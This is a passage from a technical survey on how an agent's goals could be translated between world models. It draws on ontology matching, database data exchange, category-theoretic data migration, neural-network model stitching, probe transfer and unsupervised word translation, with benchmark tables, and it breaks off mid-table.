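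In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) show that any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensations. Conversely, a good condensation provides a weaker kind of natural latent for every group of givens, which we can recover from all but one of the givens in that group. The two theories also share their main restriction, since in a perfect condensation each given alone must determine every latent that contributes to it.

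Perfect condensation is often impossible. If the givens are the two switches and the lamp, answering all three questions from separate notebooks takes 3 bits, although any two answers determine the third. A single shared notebook needs only 2 bits, but then answering a question about one switch means reading 2 bits instead of 1. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, because the clerks can do unlimited work with the notebooks they fetch.

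The latents of two approximate condensations may also fail to match one-to-one. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives the example of a random walk in which the latents are copies of the walker's position at selected times. If two models select different times, a few latents in one model nearly determine each latent in the other. Translating a goal about the position at one selected time would therefore require combining several of the other model's latents. Eisenstat's main example with stronger agreement uses the biases of many dice as latents. He acknowledges that this example is artificial and asks for better ones.

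Experiments have barely begun. Kirchner, noting that Eisenstat's paper contains no algorithm for finding a good condensation, uses the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models. On the openings of 50,000 children's stories, sparse autoencoders scored better than principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, and both beat random directions. Principal component analysis scored better than the autoencoders when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, because each autoencoder feature captured only one word. On random passages from the web, no method found much worth sharing. Kirchner suspects that this was because the givens were word positions, which have no consistent role in random passages, and that grammatical units might work better. None of these experiments tested whether two good condensations of the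 same data agree, which an agent translating its goal would rely on.

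## Ontology matching and schema mapping in databases and knowledge bases

The theory of natural latents guarantees that some concepts have counterparts in a new model, but it doesn't identify them. Programs that combine databases have to work out which terms correspond, because two hospitals may keep the same kind of records in different tables, and two groups of biologists may describe the same organs in different terms. Computer scientists call this task ontology matching. An ontology here is a formal vocabulary that lists classes, such as "paper" and "reviewer", with their properties and some logical rules. Unlike a world model, it usually has no actions or probabilities.

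### Correspondences and alignments

A correspondence consists of one term from each vocabulary, a relation between them (such as "same as" or "narrower than") and often a confidence score from 0 to 1. An alignment is a set of correspondences and serves the same purpose as the translation map $\phi$, except that it can leave terms unmatched or relate one term to several.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) lists the evidence that matchers use as labels, structure, instances and logical axioms. Suppose one vocabulary for academic conferences contains Paper, Reviewer and Chair, and another contains Article, Referee and Chair. A matcher might work like this:

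1. **Names.** The two Chairs match exactly, and a thesaurus suggests that Paper matches Article.
2. **Structure.** Reviewers assess papers in one vocabulary and referees assess articles in the other, so if Paper matches Article, Reviewer probably matches Referee.
3. **Instances.** If the same forty people appear under Reviewer in one database and under Referee in the other, that match becomes more likely.
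4. **Logical repair.** Suppose Chair is a person in the first vocabulary and a piece of furniture in the second, and both vocabularies state that no person is furniture. Matching the two Chairs would then make it impossible for anything to be a chair, so the matcher drops the correspondence.

The structural step resembles the search for a homomorphism, but here it starts from matches that names have already supplied.

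### How well matchers do

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matchers almost every year since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) has the latest full results. The next results are due at a workshop in late October 2026 (OAEI, *2026 Campaign*, 2026).

The anatomy test pairs 2,744 classes for mouse anatomy with 3,304 for human anatomy. The conference test pairs seven small vocabularies with one another, for 21 tasks. Experts prepared a reference alignment for each task. Precision ($P$) is the share of a matcher's correspondences that appear in the reference, recall ($R$) is the share of the reference correspondences that the matcher finds, and the F-measure combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. The last row of the table shows a baseline that matches only identical names, after minor clean-up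 such as ignoring capitalization.

| System | Anatomy: precision | Anatomy: recall | Anatomy: F | Anatomy: recall where names differ | Conference: precision | Conference: recall | Conference: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| ALIN | 0.942 | 0.884 | 0.912 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
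| LogMapLLM | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | 0.59 | – | – | – |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| LSMatch | 0.952 | 0.634 | 0.761 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Identical names | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Two of these systems use large language models. Agent-OM, described by Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025) in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, came second on the anatomy test but fourth on the conference test. LogMapLLM uses a language model to check LogMap's uncertain matches. This raised precision from 0.917 to 0.964 but slightly lowered recall, so the language model mostly helped by rejecting bad matches and did not find ones that LogMap had missed.

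High scores don't guarantee that an alignment is logically coherent. On anatomy, four of the five versions of LogMap, and no other system, produced alignments under which every class could have members. On the conference test, Agent-OM's alignments caused 136 contradictions like the one the two Chairs would cause, and LogMap's caused none. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues also report that the best matchers have plateaued.

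### How much depends on shared labels

De Blanc's method could not use the names in these vocabularies, because his first requirement is that renaming the states must make no difference. Matchers rely mostly on those names. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) calls many of the anatomy matches "rather trivial", though others need careful analysis and sometimes medical knowledge. The baseline finds 62% of the reference alignment, and identical names account for about two thirds of the correct matches that even Matcha finds. The remaining third doesn't measure how well structure works alone, because matchers also use synonyms and similar spellings.

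Translating the vocabularies into other languages is a rough way to change the names while keeping the structure. In OAEI's multilingual version of the conference test, LogMap's recall was 0.10. A matcher designed for several languages did best, with a recall of 0.30 and an F-measure of 0.44. The change of language would have mattered much less if structure had been enough to identify the terms.

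A pharmacology test isolates the effect more cleanly. Its entries link drugs, gene variants and symptoms. One records that codeine doesn't have its usual effect on people with a certain gene variant. The entries have no names, so a matcher can only compare what they link to. LogMap matched none of them. When Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues added names, LogMap produced matches, and changing the links then didn't change its answers. Matcha matched unnamed entries in trials with two entries at a time, but ran out of memory on the real tasks, the smallest of which had about 5,000 entries.

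Even this test isn't free of labels in de Blanc's sense, because a matcher can use background data about which drugs and genes are the same. These known matches resemble the sensor and motor symbols that de Blanc's two models share.

Ontology matching still seems to depend on names, even with language models. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) found the models good at proposing matches between similarly worded terms but limited in their use of structure. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* cites a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues in which a prompting method that had worked on OAEI's tests lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished alignment. They attributed the drop to the number of possible matches and to terms that were broader or narrower than their counterparts.

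Names can also mislead. In a test on vocabularies for recycling and materials, all of Matcha's highest-confidence matches were wrong, and every system wrongly matched some terms because they shared a word. But names are useful on the whole because a person chose each one to indicate what a term refers to, and matching predictions or dynamics can't provide that information. A learned world model has no such names for its hidden states unless someone adds them.

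### Broader, narrower and composite terms

A better world model often divides things differently from the old one, and matchers handle such differences poorly. OAEI's 2025 campaign added a test in which systems had to recognise broader, narrower and overlapping terms as well as equivalent ones. On five pairs of industrial product catalogues, the best average F-measure was about 9%. Giving credit for partial overlap raised it to about 13%.

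Some terms in one vocabulary match only a combination of terms in another. For example, one conference vocabulary has a class for accepted papers, while another has papers and decisions, so the match is "a paper whose decision is acceptance". Matcha was the only system to attempt such matches in the conference test, and it got none of them right. Good scores on equivalent terms understate how much these failures matter for translating a utility function. If an agent values accepted papers, translating its goal to "paper" would make it value rejected papers just as much.

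### Data exchange and certain answers

Even a correct mapping between two databases may not determine what the new database should contain. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues developed a theory of this problem, called data exchange, in 2005. Suppose the old database has a table Worker with a single column for names, which contains Ana and Ben. The new table, Employee, also has a column for departments. The mapping is the rule that every worker is an employee in some department:

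$$\forall x\,\big[\text{Worker}(x)\rightarrow\exists y\;\text{Employee}(x,y)\big].$$

A solution is any new database that satisfies the rule. Here are two solutions, and a third table with placeholders $N_1$ and $N_2$ for the unknown departments:

| Name | Department in solution 1 | Department in solution 2 | Department in universal solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Sales | Sales | $N_1$ |
| Ben | Sales | Accounts | $N_2$ |

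The table with placeholders is a universal solution, which means a homomorphism maps it into every other solution while keeping the known values fixed. For example, replacing both placeholders with Sales gives solution 1. Other solutions may also contain extra rows. Fagin and colleagues identify practical conditions under which a universal solution exists and a program can compute one efficiently.

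Different solutions give different answers to the same question, so a database can return only the certain answers, which Hernich defines as those that hold in every solution. If $q(J)$ is the set of answers to a question $q$ in solution $J$, the certain answers are

$$\text{certain}(q)=\bigcap_{J\text{ a solution}}q(J).$$

Ana and Ben are certain answers to "Who is an employee?", but "Who works in Sales?" has none.

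A program can find these without checking every solution. For questions that use only "and", "or" and "there is", it can query the universal solution as if the placeholders were ordinary values, then discard any answer that contains a placeholder. This method can fail for questions that involve "not". For example, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are different symbols, so Ana and Ben appear to work in different departments in the universal solution, but both work in Sales in solution 1.

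Certain answers can also be too cautious. Even if a rule only copies a table of employees, a solution may contain rows that were not in the original, so Carl can't be ruled out as an employee even though he appears nowhere in the data. Database researchers have since proposed narrower definitions of a solution to avoid such results.

### Preferences that hold under every translation

This suggests a rule for utility functions, though applying it to preferences is an inference that goes beyond the theory of data exchange. An agent with several admissible translations could keep only the preferences on which they all agree, so that it prefers state $a$ to state $b$ only if $U(\phi(a))>U(\phi(b))$ for every admissible map $\phi$.

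Take the new room model with its frosty, mild and hot states, and the old utilities of 0 for cold and 1 for warm. Suppose that every admissible map sends frosty to cold and hot to warm, but that mild could be either, or a mixture:

| Where the map sends mild | Frosty | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half cold, half warm | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Warm | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent still prefers hot to frosty. It also still ranks hot at least as high as mild, and mild at least as high as frosty, so it can safely aim for hot. But it has no settled preference between mild and a 50-50 gamble on frosty and hot, because the gamble is worth 0.5 and mild could be worth anything from 0 to 1.

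Gaps like this can lead an agent into bad trades. Suppose it accepts any swap that isn't worse under every translation. It could exchange the even gamble for mild, and then mild for a gamble with only a 40% chance of hot, which is certainly worse than the even gamble. To avoid this, it could remember the options it has given up and refuse anything certainly worse than one of them.

A larger problem is deciding which translations are admissible. In a database, a person writes the rule that defines the solutions. An agent might instead accept every map whose score is close to the best, but a loose threshold could admit a map that reverses a preference, and a strict one could exclude the right map. If symmetry makes several maps fit equally well, the agent can't use fit to exclude any of them. On the featureless ring of four cells, it would lose every preference between individual cells.

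### Functorial data migration

*Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak, 2010) describes databases with category theory in a way that closely resembles a pullback of utilities. A schema, the plan of a database, is a category with a vertex for each table and an arrow for each column. An instance, the data themselves, assigns a set of rows to each table and a function to each column.

The schema can also declare that two paths of arrows always lead to the same result. Spivak's example is a landline telephone, whose area code gives the region where the phone is located. The path from phone to number to region therefore agrees with the path from phone to location to region. The two paths can disagree for a mobile phone, because its owner can carry it to another region. A translation between schemas must preserve these equations, so it can't map the landline table and its columns to the mobile table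 and its matching columns. However, this requirement covers only the equations that the schema's designer wrote down.

A translation $F$ from schema $C$ to schema $D$ carries data the other way, from $D$ to $C$. If $J$ is an instance on $D$, its pullback is

$$\Delta_F(J)=J\circ F.$$

To fill a table in $C$, the program finds the table in $D$ that $F$ sends it to and copies that table's rows. This is the same operation as $U\circ\phi$, with sets of rows in place of numbers.

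In Spivak's worked example, $C$ has one table of names and social security numbers and another of names and salaries. $D$ has a single table with all the columns, and $F$ sends both of the smaller tables to it. The pullback splits the large table in two.

There are two standard ways to move data forward, from $C$ to $D$. Spivak's example starts with three people in the table of social security numbers and four in the table of salaries. Only Sue Smith and Alice Jones appear in both.

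- The right pushforward, $\Pi_F$, joins the two tables wherever the names match, so the large table has two rows, for Sue and Alice. Bob Smith disappears because he has no recorded salary.
- The left pushforward, $\Sigma_F$, takes the union, so the large table has seven rows. Bob keeps his row with a placeholder for his salary, but Sue and Alice each appear twice, because nothing in the schema identifies their two records as the same person.

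*Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) gives a mnemonic in which $\Delta$ stands for "duplicate or destroy", $\Sigma$ for "sum" and $\Pi$ for "product". The placeholders in the left pushforward serve the same purpose as those in a universal solution. *Algebraic Data Integration* (2015) gives a data exchange example in which the left pushforward produces exactly the desired result.

The pullback is also much easier to compute. *Categorical Data Structures for Technical Computing* (2021) notes that the pushforwards can be difficult to compute and can produce infinite results. Suppose a company moves a plain list of employees into a schema where every employee has a manager who is also an employee. The left pushforward creates a manager for each person, then a manager for that manager, and so on forever, unless an equation in the schema stops the chain.

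### Utilities for states with no counterpart

The two pushforwards suggest what to do when an agent has only a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. As with certain preferences, applying them to utility functions is an inference. Because utilities are ordered numbers, the left pushforward becomes a maximum and the right one a minimum:

$$(\Sigma_\psi U)(t)=\max_{s:\,\psi(s)=t}U(s),\qquad(\Pi_\psi U)(t)=\min_{s:\,\psi(s)=t}U(s).$$

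If no old state maps to $t$, the left version gives $t$ the lowest possible utility and the right version gives it the highest.

Suppose $\psi$ sends cold to frosty and warm to hot, and utilities must lie between 0 and 1. The left pushforward gives frosty, mild and hot the utilities $(0,0,1)$, and the right one gives $(0,1,1)$. These are the two extreme translations in the table of preferences above. If the new model contains many unfamiliar states, an agent using the left version would avoid them, while an agent using the right version would value them as highly as the best state it knew. Both constructions are natural in category theory, which provides no basis for choosing between them for a particular goal.

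### What lossy mappings lose

Translating data and then translating it back may not restore the original. Sending Spivak's two tables through the join and back loses everyone except Sue and Alice. Sending them through the union and back leaves both tables with seven rows, many containing placeholders.

A round trip in the other direction can introduce false data. Suppose the large table contains two people named Sue Smith, with different social security numbers and salaries. Splitting the table and rejoining the parts by name produces four rows, two of which pair one Sue's social security number with the other's salary. Neither step is faulty on its own, but the split discards the link between each number and its salary, so the join returns every combination with a matching name.

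An agent that changes models repeatedly would therefore do better to keep its original model and utility function and translate from those each time, if it can. Placeholders could be another safeguard. De Blanc's method gave the middle cell of the long corridor a utility of 1.495, without indicating that this number was a compromise between two predictions. A placeholder for a value between 1 and 2 would preserve the order of the cells and show the uncertainty to anyone checking the translation.

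### Experts and corrections

Ontology matching works as well as it does partly because people can check the results. Developers can compare a matcher's output with a reference alignment and fix the mistakes. An agent that has just adopted an unfamiliar model has no reference alignment for it, and perhaps nobody understands both models well enough to write one.

Experts don't always agree, even about familiar concepts. OAEI (2025) describes a version of the conference reference in which a group of people voted on each match. Some matches that the original experts had accepted received almost no support. After OAEI removed every match that fewer than half the group supported, ALIN's recall rose from 0.70 to 0.81.

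Asking questions helps if the answers are reliable. OAEI tests this with a simulated expert who answers whether a proposed match is correct, and who makes mistakes at a chosen rate. On the conference test, ALIN's F-measure changed as follows:

| Simulated expert | F-measure | Share of "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | – |
| No errors | 0.790 | 100% |
| 10% errors | 0.708 | 56% |
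| 20% errors | 0.635 | 36% |
| 30% errors | 0.574 | 24% |

At an error rate of 20%, the expert's help was already worse than none. The "yes" answers became unreliable so quickly because most of the matches ALIN asked about were wrong, so the expert had many more chances to approve a bad match than to reject a good one. LogMap asked fewer than half as many questions on the same test, and an expert with a 30% error rate reduced its F-measure only from 0.686 to 0.680.

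An agent could ask its designers similar questions about which new states count as warm. They would probably answer well about ordinary rooms, but they might err far more often about states in an unfamiliar physical theory. A wrong match in a database also tends to produce a strange record that someone can correct later, whereas an agent may act on a wrong match in its utility function before anyone notices.

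## Model stitching between neural networks

Database matchers rely on names that people chose, but a neural network's internal activations have no names. Researchers can instead feed the same pictures or sentences to two networks and record the activations of both, which gives thousands of matched pairs without asking an expert. Model stitching uses these shared inputs to join two trained networks. A researcher cuts both networks, connects the front of one to the back of the other through a small trained layer, and measures how much accuracy the combination loses.

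### The stitching layer as a translation map

Let $A$ be the old network and $B$ the new one. The first $m$ layers of the new network, $B_{\le m}$, turn an input into a list of activations. The layers of the old network after layer $\ell$, written $A_{>\ell}$, turn activations into an answer. With a stitching layer $s$ between them, the combined network is

$$A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le m}.$$

Stitching has the form of a pullback. The new network produces a state, the stitching layer $s$ translates it into a state of the old network, and the old network's later layers evaluate the result. If a utility function $u$ is defined on the old network's activations at layer $\ell$, its translation to the new network is $u\circ s$.

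Training changes only $s$ and leaves both networks as they were. The usual objective is

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal S}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(A_{>\ell}(s(B_{\le m}(x))),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the family of permitted layers and the loss $L$ compares the network's answer with the correct label $y$. The stitching penalty is the combined network's loss on fresh test examples minus the old network's own loss.

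This version needs labelled data. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) also gives versions that need only inputs. One replaces the label $y$ with the old network's output. Another, called direct matching, minimises the distance between $s(B_{\le m}(x))$ and the old activations $A_{\le\ell}(x)$. An agent changing models could use either, as long as both networks accept the same inputs.

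If $s$ could be any function, a penalty of zero would prove very little. If the new network's activations are different for every input, $s$ could recover the input from them and run the front of the old network on it. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), who introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, note that an invertible representation always has such a map. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about mapping any network to any algorithm relies on the same freedom to use any function as the map.

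Researchers therefore keep the layer simple. In image networks it is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the features at every position and can't move information between positions. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) checked that this layer was not learning the task by itself. They stitched the front of an untrained network to the back of a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially when they cut at a late layer. When they instead retrained the whole back half, a trained front and a random one could give similar results.

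### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi stitched three networks into AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. One had learned from ImageNet, the same collection of labelled photographs as AlexNet, one from photographs of places, and one from both. They trained the stitching layers on ImageNet pictures. AlexNet alone got 43% of its first guesses wrong, and the stitched networks had these error rates:

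| Layers replaced | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on both | Front trained on places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Connecting the networks without a stitching layer gave an error rate above 99%. The early layers seem interchangeable, while the later ones are more specialised.

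Bansal and colleagues used newer architectures and lost less accuracy. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The pairs included ResNet-18s, a much deeper ResNet and a vision transformer, and stitching added at most about 3 percentage points of error at any layer. On ImageNet, they stitched ResNet-50s that had learned their features without labels into one trained with labels, which added at most about 5 points of error.

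Accuracy even rose when Bansal and colleagues replaced the front of a network trained on 10,000 pictures with the front of one trained on 25,000. This is the result we would want when an agent upgrades its perception and keeps its goal. It also supports de Blanc's expectation that good models of the same world resemble each other, at least for networks that learn similar tasks from similar data.

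However, these penalties depend only on the information the task requires. Bansal and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a stitching layer can discard a thousand irrelevant random numbers that would distort other measures of similarity. For translation it can be a serious drawback. If the old network also represents whether a room is warm, a stitching layer trained only to name the furniture may discard that information.

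Direct matching is fitted to reproduce every old activation, so it is a better choice when the goal may depend on something outside the task. But it gives little weight to activations that vary little. If warmth varies a tenth as much as the other activations, losing it completely adds only a hundredth as much squared error as losing one of the others.

### Stitching networks that use different information

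In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) fed activations from a late layer of one small ResNet into a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the stitching layer was producing activations that differed from those the receiving layer normally gets but led to the same answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also warns that stitched representations can perform well while failing basic checks, such as identifying which layers correspond in networks with the same architecture. It recommends direct matching as a compromise.

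Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built networks that they knew relied on different information. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a fixed colour for each digit. One network learned from pictures with the colours shuffled, so only shape predicted the label. Another learned from plain patches of colour with no digits. They then joined the front of the colour network to the back of the shape network with a stitching layer, which they trained on pictures where colour and shape agreed. The stitched network was more accurate on those pictures than the shape network alone.

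The colour network might have passed on information about shapes without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested a stitching layer on plain colour patches, which gave it no shape information to translate. The receiver had learned only from greyscale digits. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on digits.

They also replaced the front network with clusters of random numbers. When the cut was at the third of six possible points or later, an ImageNet classifier sorted these clusters with 97% to 100% accuracy, compared with 76% on real photographs. The front of an ImageNet network joined to the back of a birdsong classifier sorted photographs into ten classes with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network scored 78% on its own task.

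Smith and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a translation error. They cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a stitching layer, which they trained with every label shifted by one. The stitched network learned to call a 7 an 8 with little or no loss of accuracy, especially when stitched at later layers. A utility function defined on the receiver's activations that valued 8s would now value 7s.

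Linear algebra explains why a simple layer can do this. Suppose the front network's activations form ten tight clusters with linearly independent centres $c_1,\dots,c_{10}$, and the back network recognises ten activations $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$ as the ten digits. For any permutation $\pi$ of the digits, some linear map satisfies

$$s(c_i)=t_{\pi(i)}\quad\text{for every } i.$$

A linear layer can pair the clusters in any of $10!$ (about 3.6 million) ways, and the labels alone determine which pairing it learns. Smith and colleagues also think clustering is the main reason for their results, and accuracy fell when they made the clusters noisier.

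Stitching did not work for every pair of networks. When the front came from a network trained on pictures with altered textures and the back from an ImageNet network, the combination classified at most 49% of the altered pictures correctly. The ImageNet network scores 76% on ordinary photographs, but the front's own network managed only 56% on the altered ones. Some of the successful experiments also departed from the original method by training the stitching layer on a task the receiver had never learned, using supplied labels that connected unrelated things. But the first colour experiment followed the original method, and it is the most worrying for translation because an agent could make the same mistake with correctly labelled data.

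### Testing what the new network ignores

In reply, Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that ordinary stitching fails to check which inputs a network treats as the same. They trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and another on copies in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. The second network was barely better than chance on ordinary pictures. Yet when they stitched its early layers to the first network's later layers and tested the result on pictures with the coloured pixels, its answers closely matched the first network's for stitches at the deeper layers. This happened whether they trained the stitching layer on labels, on the first network's answers or by direct matching.

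They start with random noise and adjust it until the front network gives nearly the same activations as it does for a real picture. They train the stitching layer on these artificial inputs, using the receiving network's own response to each as the target, and then test the stitched network on real pictures.

A network that uses only the telltale pixel may produce the same activations for a cat and for noise with the cat pixel added. The receiving network can distinguish the two, so the stitching layer learns to map those activations to a response to noise and then fails on real cats. In this test, agreement between the two networks fell to chance.

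The test checks something that every translation needs, which is that the new model doesn't merge states that the old utility function must distinguish.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also found that an ordinary stitching layer could learn to use pixel clues that neither network had been exposed to, so the layer itself was adding information. Their test greatly reduced the layer's use of these clues, often almost to zero.

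The test may be too strict, though, because it requires the new network to reproduce the old one's responses to strange, noise-like pictures, and those responses may be accidents of training. Pairs of networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to pictures consistently scored higher than other pairs, which suggests that quirks lower the scores of ordinary networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity for judging which method is right.

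### Transferring probes and steering directions

Work on language models comes closer to moving values from one network to another. Probes like the one that located the taxi can also detect concepts such as whether a statement is true. A steering direction is a pattern that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps, which are linear maps plus a constant, between smaller and larger models of the same family. They ran both models on general internet text and matched the activations directly, without labels. They also trained the maps in each direction to undo each other. The stitched models predicted the next word worse than the receiving model did by itself, by these increases in loss:

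| Models | Small front, large back | Large front, small back | Small to large and back to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 27% | 17% | under 1% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 11% | 9% | under 1% |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 39% | 8% | under 1% |

As the last column shows, the two Gemma maps nearly undo each other, yet using one to run the large model on the small model's activations raises the loss by 39%. De Blanc's observation that his corridor maps nearly undid each other is therefore weak evidence that either was a good translation.

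To transfer a probe, Chen and colleagues mapped the 160-million-parameter model's activations to the 70-million-parameter model's and applied the smaller model's probe. The transferred probe was about as accurate, on average over eight classification tasks, as a probe trained on the larger model. The transfer is a pullback along a map from a new model (the larger) to an old one (the smaller), and it used no labelled examples from the new model.

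Steering was less reliable. Chen and colleagues took directions that make a Gemma model answer in another European language and moved them between the two model sizes. The transferred directions worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and did better for more common ones. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

They also transferred sparse autoencoders. The transferred versions were worse than ones trained on the larger model, but starting training from them saved 30% to 50% of the computation needed to reach high accuracy in the Pythia models. Between the GPT-2 models, features that track sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features that track meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Most goals concern the second kind, so a transfer could do well on average and still lose the concept a goal depends on.

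Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, worked across families, with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted affine maps on neutral text without labels for the concepts they later tested, truthfulness and sentiment. Probes and steering directions travel differently. If $M$ maps the new model's activations $h$ to the old model's, then ignoring the constant, an old probe $w$ gives the score

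$$w\cdot(Mh)=(M^{\mathsf T}w)\cdot h,$$

so $M^{\mathsf T}w$ is the probe for the new model. A steering direction is a change in activations, so it needs a map from the old model to the new one.

The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. For example, if the model's own probe ranks a positive example above a negative one 90% of the time (chance is 50%), the transferred probe would do so 82% to 86% of the time. Steering directions kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

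*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation between two models' vectors for shared concepts, then uses it to transfer steering vectors between the models for concepts left out of the fit. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) learns one affine map from paired activations across architectures, then replaces the receiving model's activations with the translated ones.

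A reward head, the final layer that turns a reward model's activations into a score, usually has the same linear form as a probe, so the formula above could also carry it to a new model. But training a system to maximise the score would test the translation much harder than labelled sentences do. Sadeghi and Becker found that, at the main layer they tested in each of three models, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best steered the model towards it. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A probe can rely on things that merely accompany a concept, and a system that maximises the probe's score may increase those things instead.

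A reinforcement learning agent could likewise combine one network's perception with another's control. Even small errors matter here, because each action changes what the agent sees next. A layer fitted to recorded images might perform well on them and still lead a robot into situations the recordings never covered, much as occasional detours exposed faults in the taxi-route networks.

### From good performance to a preserved goal

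Even if the stitched network performs as well as the old one, a utility function that reads the translated activations may no longer refer to the same things. The layer may translate new activations into the right old ones on the training data, but nothing in the fitting guarantees that it does so elsewhere.

Suppose the new network has two activations, $h_1$ for a smile and $h_2$ for the word "happy", while the old network has one, for a smile. A linear stitching layer computes $s(h)=w_1h_1+w_2h_2$. Like the feedback in Lang and Forré's setting, the pictures whose expression and text always agreed fix only the sum of the weights, $w_1+w_2=1$. For a smiling picture labelled "sad", the layer outputs $w_1$, which could be any number.

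In general, if a linear map $N$ sends every activation in the training data to zero, then $s+N$ fits that data exactly as well as $s$. Testing on more pictures from the same source doesn't distinguish the two maps, because those pictures produce the same two patterns of activation. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the generalisation error of stitched networks using a measure of how similarly the two networks compare inputs. But generalisation error normally means the error on new examples from the same source, so a low value would not show whether the stitched network handles the mismatched pictures correctly either.

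The weights then depend on the fitting method. Sadeghi and Becker use ridge regression, which penalises large weights and would make $w_1$ and $w_2$ equal, at about one half each. An agent with this translation could raise a picture's utility from 0 to 0.5 by writing "happy" on it. If larger lettering raised $h_2$ to 4, the utility would be 2, higher than that of any ordinary picture of someone smiling.

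Shared inputs offer a remedy that de Blanc's method lacks. The agent can make a smiling picture captioned "sad", show it to both networks and check the old one's activation. If it is 1, then $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, and no human label is needed. Shared inputs can also break symmetries. If two networks have learned the mirrored corridor and receive the same history of moves, their activations match each cell with itself once the history reveals the agent's position, which rules out the reflection.

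But the old network can settle such questions only where its responses are reliable. If it never saw a mismatched picture during training, its smile detector may respond partly to the text, and direct matching would copy that mistake into the new goal. An agent whose sensors have changed may be unable to run both networks on the same inputs, and would then have to match their activations without paired examples.

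## Matching representations without paired examples

Researchers have tested whether structure alone is enough to match vectors from separately trained networks. They withhold the correct pairing between the two sets of vectors, search for a map, and then check the map against that pairing. These experiments are the closest available test of de Blanc's first requirement, that a translation should depend only on structure. The structure here consists of similarities between items rather than transitions between states, and the two networks share no sensor or motor symbols.

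### Translating words

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane". Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, used embeddings learned from each language's Wikipedia to translate words without a dictionary. For English and Spanish, the method works like this:

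1. A matrix $W$ turns English vectors into candidate Spanish ones. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these from real Spanish vectors, while $W$ learns to fool it. $W$ stays close to a rotation, so it nearly preserves the distances between words.
2. The program translates the most frequent words and keeps the pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour. This gives a provisional dictionary.
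3. If $X$ holds the English vectors in this dictionary and $Y$ the Spanish ones, the program replaces $W$ with the orthogonal matrix that minimises $\|WX-Y\|$. This problem has an exact solution.
4. To translate a word, the program looks for the closest Spanish vector, with a correction for "hubs", which are vectors close to a great many others.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop training that doesn't rely on known translations. Conneau and colleagues used the average similarity between words and their predicted translations, which tracked actual accuracy well.

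Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the method on languages less suited to it. The table shows how often the first translation from English was right. The first six rows come from Conneau and colleagues, who compared the method with one that used a 5,000-word dictionary. The other six come from Søgaard and colleagues, who compared it with one that used only words spelled the same in both languages.

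| Target language | No known pairs | Some known pairs |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
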